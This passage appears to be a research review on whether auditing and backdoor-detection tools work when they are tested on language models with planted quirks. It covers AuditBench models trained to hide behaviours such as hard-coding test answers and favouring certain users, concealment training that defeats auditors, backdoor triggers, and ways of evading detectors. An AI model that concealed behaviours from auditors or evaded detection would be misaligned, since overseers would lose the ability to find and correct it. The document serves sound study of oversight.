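Minder and colleagues recommend diluting the quirk data with unrelated data. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by using the activation oracle to compare pure and mixed versions of eight OLMo organisms. The mixed versions used equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, which is far more dilution than Minder and colleagues needed to see an effect. Mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two comparisons, substantially raised it in two, and left it essentially unchanged in four.

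Matching the strength of the quirk may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier experiment, the false belief also weakened as the trace disappeared. If dilution makes an organism harder to read partly by weakening the quirk, training the quirk back to its original strength could restore some of the trace. This explanation is only a possibility, because the studies also used different tools and different sets of unrelated data.

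Another flaw was that about 36% of the unrelated dataset Szablewski and colleagues used to dilute the conversations and preference pairs consisted of duplicates, so the models saw less varied data than dilution is supposed to provide. This could have weakened the effect of mixing, though it doesn't obviously explain why some mixed organisms became easier to read.

### Students that learn the quirk second-hand

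The largest drop in readability came from distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the answers of another (the teacher). Szablewski and colleagues had each organism answer prompts on its quirk's subject, then trained a clean copy of the other base model on those answers, so OLMo organisms taught Gemma students and vice versa. They made 96 students this way and stopped training each one when its quirk expression rate was close to its teacher's.

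| Group | Activation-oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated organisms alone | 10.8% |
| Students of directly trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Students whose teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students whose teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students whose teachers were fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students whose teachers had integrated training | 4.8% |

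Students were less readable on average for every quirk and both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. The lowest figures are close to the rate at which judges passed descriptions of the wrong quirk. The other three tools showed similar trends.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that organisms are easy to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style, and fine-tuning leaves traces of that style along with the quirk. Students are trained instead on the teacher's own answers, which show the quirk in the teacher's ordinary style. If they are right, more than half of the oracle's success on directly trained organisms came from something that wasn't needed to produce the quirk, since the students showed the quirk about as often.

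Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, which complicates this explanation. Twelve other students had teachers with no special training, only an instruction in the prompt to show the quirk. The researchers left that instruction out of the students' training data, yet the oracle read these students unusually well. This may be because some of them showed the quirk in up to 3.2% of unrelated answers, and some were easy to identify from ordinary answers alone.

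### Why less readable does not mean more realistic

The experiment shows that the tools' results depend on something besides how often the quirk appears, but it doesn't establish that the students and the integrated organisms are realistic or that the rest are contaminated by artifacts. Nobody knows how readable a quirk would be if it arose in ordinary training, so there is no natural case to compare the organisms with. In their summary of the first version of the study, Szablewski and colleagues say they still expect integrated training to give significantly different results from fully realistic methods.

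An organism can also be hard to read because its training damaged it. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the OLMo organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the base model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The result covers one tool and a small set of organisms, and a correlation can't show that damage was the cause. Still, a benchmark maker who selects the least readable organisms might be selecting damaged ones.

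The quirk itself may differ between recipes in ways the matching misses. The expression rate covers only prompts on the quirk's subject, while the tools mostly read activations on unrelated prompts. Two organisms could mention submarines equally often in answers about war, but only one might also represent submarines in its activations when asked for a bedtime story. Different scores would then be correct, and would reflect the behaviour as much as the recipe. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that some such differences remain and have asked other researchers for better ways to match organisms.

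The models and quirks also limit how far the results apply. Models of a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour, and a preference for Italian food involves no deception. Integrated training changes only one late stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to be harder to detect the earlier in training they are acquired, because they would be more entangled with everything else the model learns, but they have not tested this.

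### Whether many recipes would fix the benchmark

They recommend that benchmarks test every tool on organisms with several quirks, training objectives, data mixtures and base models, all matched for quirk expression rate, rather than rely on a single recipe. They also want benchmarks to include students of DPO-trained teachers, which are easy to make, and integrated organisms where possible. Researchers should not treat a result on one organism as meaningful by itself.

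In the earlier example with 100 detection methods, a method that passed one test had a 27% chance of transferring. If a benchmark used five recipes with unrelated artifacts and the same pass rates, a method that passed all five would have about a 65% chance. But 41% of the good methods would fail at least one, so looking at the overall pattern of results would be better than requiring a method to pass every test.

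That gain depends on the artifacts being unrelated, and the recipes in this study overlap. The example conversations are the preference pairs with the non-preferred answers removed. For the baking quirk, the integrated organisms and the fine-tuned ones share pairs. One language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote or rewrote the quirk examples in those pairs. A tool that detects the style of those examples could do well on several recipes, which would then count as fewer than seven independent tests. Recipes from unconnected research groups would be more valuable than further variations from one group.

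Szablewski and colleagues have released all their organisms, data and code, which lets others check the work but also lets developers tune their tools on every recipe in the set. The average score would then measure how well a tool handles those recipes, and the original problem would return in a broader form. A benchmark could guard against this by keeping some recipes secret and replacing them once they become known. Keeping only some models secret would not be enough if they came from the same generator as the public ones, as TrojAI's usually did.

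Szablewski and colleagues recommend distilled students as "hard and cheap test cases", which is reasonable while the aim is variety. But if benchmark makers earned credit for organisms that defeat every tool, they would have a reason to search for training recipes that produce low detection scores. They could get low scores by damaging the model or by weakening the quirk outside the test prompts. Requiring quirks of matched strength and checking for damage would rule out the crudest ways of doing this.

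The remedy is better supported if the benchmark is used to screen tools. When readability varies 20-fold between recipes, a tool's failure on one organism may reflect the organism more than the tool, and a laboratory that dropped the tool for it could be making a mistake. Failure across many recipes, including the easy ones, is much better evidence against the tool. In the study, for example, sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, gave a signal above the noise for only one of twelve Gemma organisms on prompts unrelated to the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues therefore left them out of the main results, and limited the conclusion to the one set of features they had tried, on models of this size.

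## What failures on planted models have shown

Screening methods on planted models is worthwhile only if the methods that fail are usually weak and the screening takes less work than it saves. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, offers evidence on both points because it tests many tools on the same planted models and compares each with simply talking to the model.

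### How AuditBench tests a tool

Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives Anthropic researchers only praise and treats everyone else normally. When another version can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the expected test answers and presents it as a full solution.

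Each behaviour was taught in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal the behaviour. An automated attacker got confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote those answers to remove the confessions. The milder concealment training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger kind, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

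The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the model under test in all 13 set-ups, and it has one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate language model judges whether any of them is right. Each set-up gets 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs. The score doesn't penalise wrong guesses and every model has a planted behaviour, so it doesn't measure whether the agent can tell when there is nothing to find.

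Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples from the model. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling lets the agent write the opening words of the model's answer. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and the agent gets all the results.

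| Set-up | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The other white-box tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a second kind of steering. None of them matched the scaffolded black-box tools.

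### Failures that look deserved

Honesty steering is the clearest failure. The tool steers the model along the difference between its activations for an honest and a dishonest answer, and shows the agent the steered and unsteered replies side by side. The steered replies often contained confessions to misalignment that the model didn't have, and the agent then pursued these false leads.

Wang and colleagues saw something similar with a different investigator and different models. They trained medical models to have a bias about the patient's sex, age or race, and had an agent try to identify it. One model preferred aggressive treatment for young patients. When the researchers steered this model toward honesty, it mentioned lithium, a drug that did not appear in the case. In one run the agent used its whole budget on a theory about lithium and bipolar disorder, and it did not test the effect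 of age in any run with steering. The agent's average score on a five-point scale fell from 3.11 without steering to 1.00 with it.

This explains the failure, and the explanation would also apply to a hidden behaviour that nobody planted. But steering improved results on the models with a racial bias. The evidence is therefore a good reason not to give steered answers to an agent that can't check them, but a weaker reason to abandon steering.

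On the hardest type of model, which combined transcript training with KTO, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the easiest type. Nine of the 12 tools scored below plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. But each set-up had only 224 runs on these models, so a success rate could easily be off by 3 points through chance. All 12 tools were also compared with the same plain-chat figure, so if chance raised that figure slightly, most of them would fall below it. The results suggest that no tool helped much, but they are too noisy to show which tools are worse than the others.

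The score of the winning tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the milder concealment training and 82.6% with KTO. On transcript-trained models, its gains were modest, and with KTO they largely disappeared. The tool gets a model to write documents, and it did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Some black-box tools are therefore also sensitive to artifacts of how a behaviour was planted.

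### Whether tuning explains the failures on harder models

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models. These 12 covered six behaviours and both ways of teaching them, but only the milder concealment training. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. When KTO was used instead, the tools averaged 3.5 points less than plain chat.

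This could be overfitting to the models used for tuning. The change seems to have affected plain chat much less, since the published averages imply a success rate of about 34% on KTO models and 37% on the others. If KTO had made every behaviour harder to find, plain chat's success rate should have fallen further.

Another explanation is that KTO penalises confessions directly, so it may do most harm to tools that work by drawing them out. Scaffolded text completion also lost only 4 points between the two groups of document-trained models, so not every tool fails when the concealment training changes. A direct test would retune the same tools on some KTO models and try them on the rest. The current results show that the tools did not transfer well to KTO models, but not that tuning was the reason.

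This also makes the failures harder to interpret. A laboratory might drop a white-box tool because it did badly on KTO models, when the problem was that its settings had been chosen on easier models.

### Searching for a trigger

The task in AuditBench is to find out what a model's hidden behaviour is. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers the case where a defender already knows which behaviour to worry about and wants to find the trigger. It reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably surfaced the backdoor. The search tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse.

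*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same benchmark in more detail. The benchmark contains about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has each model's weights but no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison.

One method uses the model's gradients to adjust a string of five tokens until the model is more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Neither this search nor its variants ever recovered the planted trigger, probably because many strings can make a model comply and the search favors any string that does. A subtler trigger wouldn't fix that. This failure is a good reason not to use the method for recovering triggers, although it remains useful for finding jailbreaks.

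The failure also led Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in the post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, to add a measure of how sharply an input changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. Scanning the vocabulary with this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches. The comparison somewhat favors the scan, because it only had to choose from a list of candidates, while the searches had to construct a string.

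The simplest method was to try about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and rank them by how often they set off the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list themselves, and it came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and type of trigger, and in the top three in 17. The test shows that a trigger often stands out once it is among the candidates. Trying every token individually is practical, but trying every five-token phrase is not, because 24,000 tokens can form about 8 × 10²¹ of them.

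Even when the trigger ranked first, the ranking could mean little. In one model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also produced the label "safe".

Some of the misses are due more to the test models than to the methods, and a detector shouldn't be marked down for missing a backdoor that barely works. In Qwen3-4B, the trigger for disabling refusals ranked 345th, but even the strongest backdoor of this kind in that model worked on only 22% of prompts, and the model complied with 13% without the trigger. The backdoors meant to make answers negative had success rates of only 5% and 8% in two of the six base models.

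The ICML paper's "none" covers only the methods it tested. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. It extracts those examples from the model and reconstructs the trigger from them. Hughes and colleagues did not include the scanner in their comparison, and object that it assumes one fixed trigger phrase. The scanner also relies on traces left by planting the backdoor, so it would not help with a behaviour that nobody planted.

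The post argues for screening defences on simple backdoors because a defence that fails on these will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. But it also says that simple ways of planting a backdoor often "fry" a model, leaving it much easier to jailbreak. That damage warns a defender that something is wrong, but it makes the trigger harder to identify because so many other strings have the same effect. A more careful attacker might leave a healthier model in which the trigger stands out more, so the trigger of a simple backdoor is not always easier to find.

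### Evidence that the investigator did not use

A failure in AuditBench can come from the tool or from the agent using it. To separate the two, Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools' outputs directly. One test had a language model guess the planted behaviour from those outputs alone, and another checked whether at least 10% of the outputs gave strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent, a discrepancy the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap.

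Text completion is the most striking case. Without scaffolding, it did no better than plain chat, and the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded version performs the same operation on the same models, and it ranked first. A laboratory that had tested only the unscaffolded version would have discarded the basis of the best tool because of a fair-looking result from 896 runs.

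Sparse autoencoders, which gave little benefit on any type of model, failed partly for another reason. In the model that writes code to match the test answers, they picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't form the right hypothesis.

The average also obscures a case in which sparse autoencoders helped. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, whose features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. In a single comparison, a result this favourable to sparse autoencoders would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but among 56 models, one such case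 could turn up by chance. The agent's use of the features makes a real effect more likely. Still, this was one of the 12 models used for tuning, and activation oracles did better on it, with 14 of 16. Someone who had dropped sparse autoencoders but kept the other tools would have lost little here.

Petri is a clearer example of how an average can hide differences between behaviours. It holds long test conversations with a model and gives the agent summaries of the most worrying ones. Overall, the agent did slightly worse with Petri than with plain chat. But it recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without. The agent relied too much on the summaries and asked the model far fewer questions of its own. An auditor who ran both set-ups could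 benefit from Petri, but a screen based on the overall score would reject it.

Small changes in how someone reads a tool's output can also affect the results. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for backdoors by subtracting a base model's weights from a suspect's and translating the main directions of change into words. When they replaced the logit lens with an improved version of the Jacobian lens, words that named the backdoor ranked higher in all 12 tests. Each test used the same weight difference for both lenses, so a poor result with the logit lens would have been partly due to the translation.

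These failures should become less common as investigators improve, as Sheshadri and colleagues also expect. A decision to reject a tool based on what one small model could do with it may therefore not stay valid for long.

### Failures caused by a damaged model

Test models can have faults that the researchers didn't intend. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked the agent's transcripts, they found that models with KTO training often continued past the end of their answer and invented a reply from the user. A bug had put user messages into about 11% of the training pairs, on average. In the worst model, 66% of responses to a set of test prompts had this fault. The researchers corrected the data and retrained the affected models, which reduced the rate to 0.6%, and then repeated every experiment. Three of the retrained models still sometimes made up facts about themselves and wandered off topic,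 which the researchers consider normal for this kind of training.

They caught this fault because it was visible in the transcripts. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should check for less visible damage before they use a model organism at all, and propose three criteria:

- The organism should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise.
- It should keep the base model's abilities, as measured by a test of general knowledge and a test of conversation.
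- Its outputs should look natural. A judge should be unable to tell its worked solutions to maths problems from the base model's, and its activations on unrelated text should not reveal what it was trained on.

Two of the model organisms that Szablewski and colleagues trained on false facts about cakes show why the first criterion isn't enough. Both showed the quirk in about 71% of relevant answers, but in ordinary conversation one repeated itself over and over while the other responded normally. The logit lens produced words related to the quirk more often in the model that responded normally.

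Across 19 of those organisms, the logit lens's success correlated with general knowledge (+0.76, as mentioned earlier), conversation quality (+0.61) and the naturalness of the maths solutions (+0.58). A sound method may therefore fail because training has broken the model, although Wang and colleagues say that these results are correlational.

They also ran a more controlled comparison. They took 80 organisms from another research group, each trained to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car, and trained new versions with the same rules from the same base model. The originals had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, some gave no reason, so an auditor learned nothing by questioning them. The new versions, trained by direct preference optimisation, kept more of the base model's abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing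 the rule where those abilities improved most. Keeping the rule and the base model fixed excludes many other explanations, but the retraining changed both the training method and the amount of damage, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of damage either.

The medical models give mixed evidence on whether damage to a model hides its planted behaviour. Among models with a racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of +0.49), but among models with a bias about the patient's sex, it revealed less in those with better conversation quality (−0.40). The second result would be unexpected if damage always hid a behaviour. Training that harms a model may sometimes also leave a more obvious trace. If so, a damaged model could produce false passes as well as false failures.

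Wang and colleagues suggest repairing organisms by moving their weights partway back to the base model's:

W = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_trained

One technique partly reverses the training that planted a behaviour by keeping only a fraction, q, of the change to each weight. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 after training, setting q to 0.8 gives 0.58. In one model with an age bias, this kept the bias at almost full strength while medical accuracy recovered somewhat. Researchers can use the technique to avoid blaming a detection method for failures caused by damage to the model. It doesn't establish that a behaviour acquired in ordinary training would look the same inside the model as a planted one.

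### When a failure justifies dropping a method

These cases suggest several conditions for a fair rejection.

- The researchers have shown that the behaviour is really there and that the model otherwise works. Several of the weaker backdoors in ToxScreen would not meet this condition.
- Something else with the same access can find the behaviour. If every method fails, as nearly happened on AuditBench's hardest models, the test may simply be too hard to separate good methods from bad ones.
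- The method has had a fair trial. Its developers could tune it on models resembling the test models, and somebody has examined its raw output as well as what an agent did with it.
- It fails on several behaviours and several planting recipes, and the results for each are available. An average can hide a method that finds what others miss.
- The planted behaviour is of a kind that the method is supposed to find.

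Petrowitsch and colleagues show why several recipes are necessary. They retrained their backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the base model on ordinary prompts. This defeated the Activation Difference Lens and a method that compares output probabilities, but had little effect on methods that compare weights. Rearranging the network's internal units, without changing what it computes, defeated the weight comparisons but had little effect on the other two methods. A laboratory that tested on only one of these variants would have rejected methods that work on the other.

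How much such a failure matters also depends on the threat. An attacker might rearrange the units to hide a backdoor, but there is no reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to do so. Failing that test should therefore count heavily against a method meant to catch attackers, but hardly at all against one meant to find behaviours that nobody planted.

Matched controls matter too. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods often ranked the trigger first or second out of the whole vocabulary. Anyone comparing the suspect model only with its base model would take this for an excellent detection, but the method ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. It had found words the model learned to process in training, and someone still had to test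 whether those words triggered any unusual behavior.

By these conditions, the case against gradient search for recovering triggers is strong, because it failed in every model, other methods found some of the same triggers, and there is a good explanation for the failure. The case against honesty steering as an aid for weak agents is fairly strong. AuditBench did not test sparse autoencoders thoroughly enough to reject them, since the researchers tried one set of features at one layer and the agent overlooked some of the best clues. But it also provides little evidence for giving them priority, because other tools helped more on the same models.

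### What a screen costs

A full AuditBench test of one tool takes 896 runs, in which the investigator writes about 22 million tokens. It also requires running a 70-billion-parameter model to answer the investigator. A large laboratory can afford this, but Sheshadri and colleagues found it impractical to repeat for every design decision.

Large failures can be detected with far fewer runs. About 180 runs each of plain chat and honesty steering would have had roughly an 80% chance of revealing a difference as big as the one observed. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take nearly 4,000 runs of each. Screening with a small number of runs can therefore identify tools that do serious harm, but can't reliably sort the many that make little difference.

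The researchers used a quicker screen themselves. While developing the steering tools, they tried directions based on personas, such as a pirate or a cartoon villain. They put 20 questions to the 12 tuning models and counted how often the answers gave strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. The persona directions did worse than the alternatives, so the researchers dropped them without running the full investigation. This saved effort in the way that defenders of screening have in mind. But nobody knows whether the decision was correct, because the tool-to-agent gap means a tool's score on a quick test may not match its value in an investigation.

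Trigger searches differ in how much computation they need. Trying 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts means collecting about 3.6 million answers for each test. Hughes and colleagues could run their tests on a single graphics processor for models of up to about 13 billion parameters, but they used a smaller judge model for one behaviour because a better one would have been too expensive.

Both groups have released their test models, which makes the cost of building them easier to share, but checking them is harder to skip. The bug in the KTO data forced Sheshadri and colleagues to retrain models and rerun finished experiments. A laboratory that had screened tools with the faulty versions would have had to reconsider every tool it had dropped. In the earlier example with 100 methods, flawed test models raised the number of good methods lost from two to eight, a loss that the price of the runs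 doesn't include.

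## Tests on flaws and behaviours nobody planted

A laboratory that screens detection methods on models with planted behaviours can't tell which methods it dropped would have worked on behaviours nobody planted, or which methods it kept will fail on them. To find out, it needs models with flaws or behaviours that arose on their own, and some way to establish what those are. Researchers have partly managed this for weaknesses in image classifiers and odd answers from chat models, but mostly not for deception.

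### Natural trojans

TrojAI's organisers wanted to know whether detectors that are good at finding malicious trojans also find natural ones well, meaning the trigger-like weaknesses of models nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on aerial photographs in which schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do. It may label a base with a pitch as a school, and an enemy who noticed this could build a pitch to disguise a base. For much of the study the researchers prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that somebody intended it.

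They began with the detectors' mistakes. In each round, they took every team's best entry and marked a clean model as a candidate if at least half of the teams had misjudged it. Candidates made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 3% or less in the other three. In one round, 36 of the 252 clean models were candidates, and half of those 36 were trained on the same dataset, one of 11, which contained Amazon grocery data.

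These figures count mistakes that detectors share, which need not indicate natural trojans. Candidate models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. That training might just make models harder for detectors to classify. The definition also can't be used to test whether detectors find natural trojans, because it relies on the detectors' own verdicts to identify candidates.

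The researchers searched more directly using traffic-sign models from round 11. For each model, they picked a sign and optimised a patch to make the model misclassify that sign, much as trigger inversion does. Overall, the patches worked about as well on clean models as on trojaned ones. But only trojaned models had small patches on the sign, the kind most like the planted triggers, that changed more than 80% of the answers. Many of those patches were in effect rediscovered triggers. When the chosen sign was one that a planted trigger affected, 73% of them produced the same wrong label as the trigger. The planted triggers themselves worked almost every time.

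Reese and colleagues conclude from this that natural weaknesses did not appear to interfere with the contest's metrics. Yet in their closing chapter they say such weaknesses often led to false positives. The choice of round may partly explain the disagreement. Only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 was misclassified by half of the teams, so that round was a poor place to look for the causes of false positives.

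If natural weaknesses are less reliable than planted triggers, detectors developed on reliable triggers might miss them for that reason alone. The organisers ran the contest detectors on some leftover models whose trojans worked too rarely for the contest. On question-answering models, the detectors did almost as well as they had in the contest, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05. On a small set of large language models, four detectors that had scored 1.00 in the contest varied widely, and the worst did about as well as random guessing. Those trojans were still planted, so the comparison tests only the effect of a weak trigger, not whether an unplanted one would be even harder to detect.

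### A score for natural weaknesses

The organisers also devised a way to score a model's natural weaknesses without looking for a patch. It takes images of one class and asks whether the model makes more errors when some irrelevant attribute changes, such as cloud cover or the time of day. If the model gets a share p of n images wrong with the attribute and a share p′ of n′ images wrong without it, the score is

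S = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p\* is the error rate for all the images together. Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of 100 cloudy pictures of hospitals and 120 of 400 clear ones. Then p is 0.6, p′ is 0.3, p\* is 0.36, and S is about 5.6, far more than chance would produce. Dividing by the square root keeps a difference based on a handful of pictures from scoring highly.

Reese and colleagues tried this on a classifier of satellite images that was right 67% of the time. For military facilities, pictures taken between eight and nine o'clock differed from the rest by a score of 14.3 in absolute value. The researchers had searched many time windows and kept the one with the largest difference, which inflates the score, but hardly enough to explain a 14. The bigger doubt is whether time of day itself matters, because the method assumes that the attributes are independent, and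 in satellite pictures the hour could easily be related to the place.

With such a score for every model, one could check whether detectors flag the models with the worst natural weaknesses, but the organisers describe that analysis as future work. They also studied language models under the heading of natural trojans, but all the trojaned models in that study had planted triggers. The question therefore remains open, and a detector's good record in the contest is no evidence either way about whether it can find natural trojans.

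### False alarms and discoveries

TrojAI's scoring counted natural trojans as false alarms, but they may be a detector's most useful findings for someone worried about hidden behaviour of any origin. A detector that transfers well to unplanted flaws could therefore lose points on such a benchmark.

Someone would have to check such discoveries before crediting them, which is feasible if the detector produces a trigger to try, but not if it outputs only a probability.

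The question doesn't even come up if a benchmark has no clean models. Pichler and colleagues, who complain that almost all defences are scored only on backdoored ones, define a detector's risk so that both kinds of error count:

risk = ½ × P(misses a backdoored model) + ½ × P(flags a clean model)

A detector that flags everything has a risk of 0.5, the same as random guessing. A model under inspection is likely to be clean, so false alarms matter more than an evenly split benchmark suggests. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored sentiment classifiers in the earlier comparison and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of each, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. If 1% of 10,000 models had backdoors, it would catch 81 of them and flag 396 clean models, so about 17% of its alarms would be correct. The 1% is illustrative, but an auditor who inspects mostly clean models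 will spend most of the time on alarms like those 396 and will have to decide which of them point to an unplanted problem.

### Behaviour with a measured cause

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a way to build an answer key for language model behaviour that nobody planted. They change the prompt and measure whether the behaviour changes, without trying to establish what goes on inside the model.

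1. They run a model on real conversations between users and chatbots, with a few added examples of tool use, and collect 30 responses to each prompt.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It does this roughly 10 to 15 times for each behaviour.
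4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated, in 26 of 30 responses, the range of numbers that a short function could return. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names had evidently caused the error, although nobody had trained the model to make it.

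Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard those in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the investigator thought worth trying. The researchers also filter out vague causes, edits that changed several things and results that didn't repeat, which leaves 1,294 claims about Gemma.

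An agent then reads the conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some agents get only the conversation, while others can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools include activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. All three kinds had previously helped auditors find planted behaviours. The table gives the AUROC for three agents.

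| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any agent, and two of them clearly hurt Gemini. Tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation here than it was for the white-box tools in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and the amount of output per call, but the effect on AUROC was never distinguishable from zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They had helped develop two of the three kinds of tool, so they had good reason to look for a benefit.

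### Why the tools did not help

The agents did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had explained a quirk of automatically reconstructed code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising. The agent first thought that the surrounding code had prompted this explanation, but changed its mind after the autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning optimisation and never the reconstructed code. The agent was right to do so, because Gemma gave the same explanation when it saw the snippet alone.

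In another case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel the user hadn't named, and it filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt. Because xqc is also a famous streamer and the descriptions were full of famous streamers, the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Successes and failures like these roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Vaguer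 hints were much more common, but combining them with a prediction based on the conversation improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

Planted quirks are easier for such tools to detect because they show up as something out of place. Karvonen and colleagues mention a model trained to keep a secret word. An auditor can look for a concept that is active as the model begins its answer but appears nowhere in the conversation. Minder and colleagues' readings from unrelated web text worked similarly. But when Gemma misreads a function because of its parameter names, those names are already in the prompt, so finding them among the activations reveals nothing new.

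### How far this shows a failure to transfer

This result is the best evidence so far that success on planted models can fail to carry over to behaviours nobody planted, but the task also changed. In an auditing game, the agent has to discover what a model is hiding. Here, the agent can see the behaviour and has to judge one possible cause. A tool could help with the first task but not the second, even if neither behaviour was planted.

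The test's true claims are also limited to behaviours that a change to the prompt can largely switch on or off. They exclude, for example, a tendency to favour one company that a model picked up in training and shows in every conversation. Such a tendency might well stand out as a planted quirk does, and the tools might find it. The test therefore leaves out the natural behaviours most like the quirks in model organisms.

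The contrast with planted models is also weaker than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. They cite AuditBench as one setting where such tools clearly helped, but its white-box tools lost their advantage when the concealment training changed. A better comparison would use training to plant some misleading cues like the parameter-name one, then score the same tools on the same prediction task for planted and unplanted cues. If the tools helped only with the planted cues, the planting would be the most likely reason.

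Karvonen and colleagues allowed agents to read activations but not to change them, for example by steering, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, since some effects of an edit may be unpredictable without trying it.

Related work on planted hints measures lost performance more directly. Researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a professor's supposed answer to a multiple-choice question, and test whether a model's explanation admits that the cue mattered. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one training method that gained 35 percentage points in this setting gained only 2 on a more general set of questions. The researchers changed the prompt rather than the model, but the problem is the same, because the test had one known cause and the method did well mainly when such a cause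 was present.

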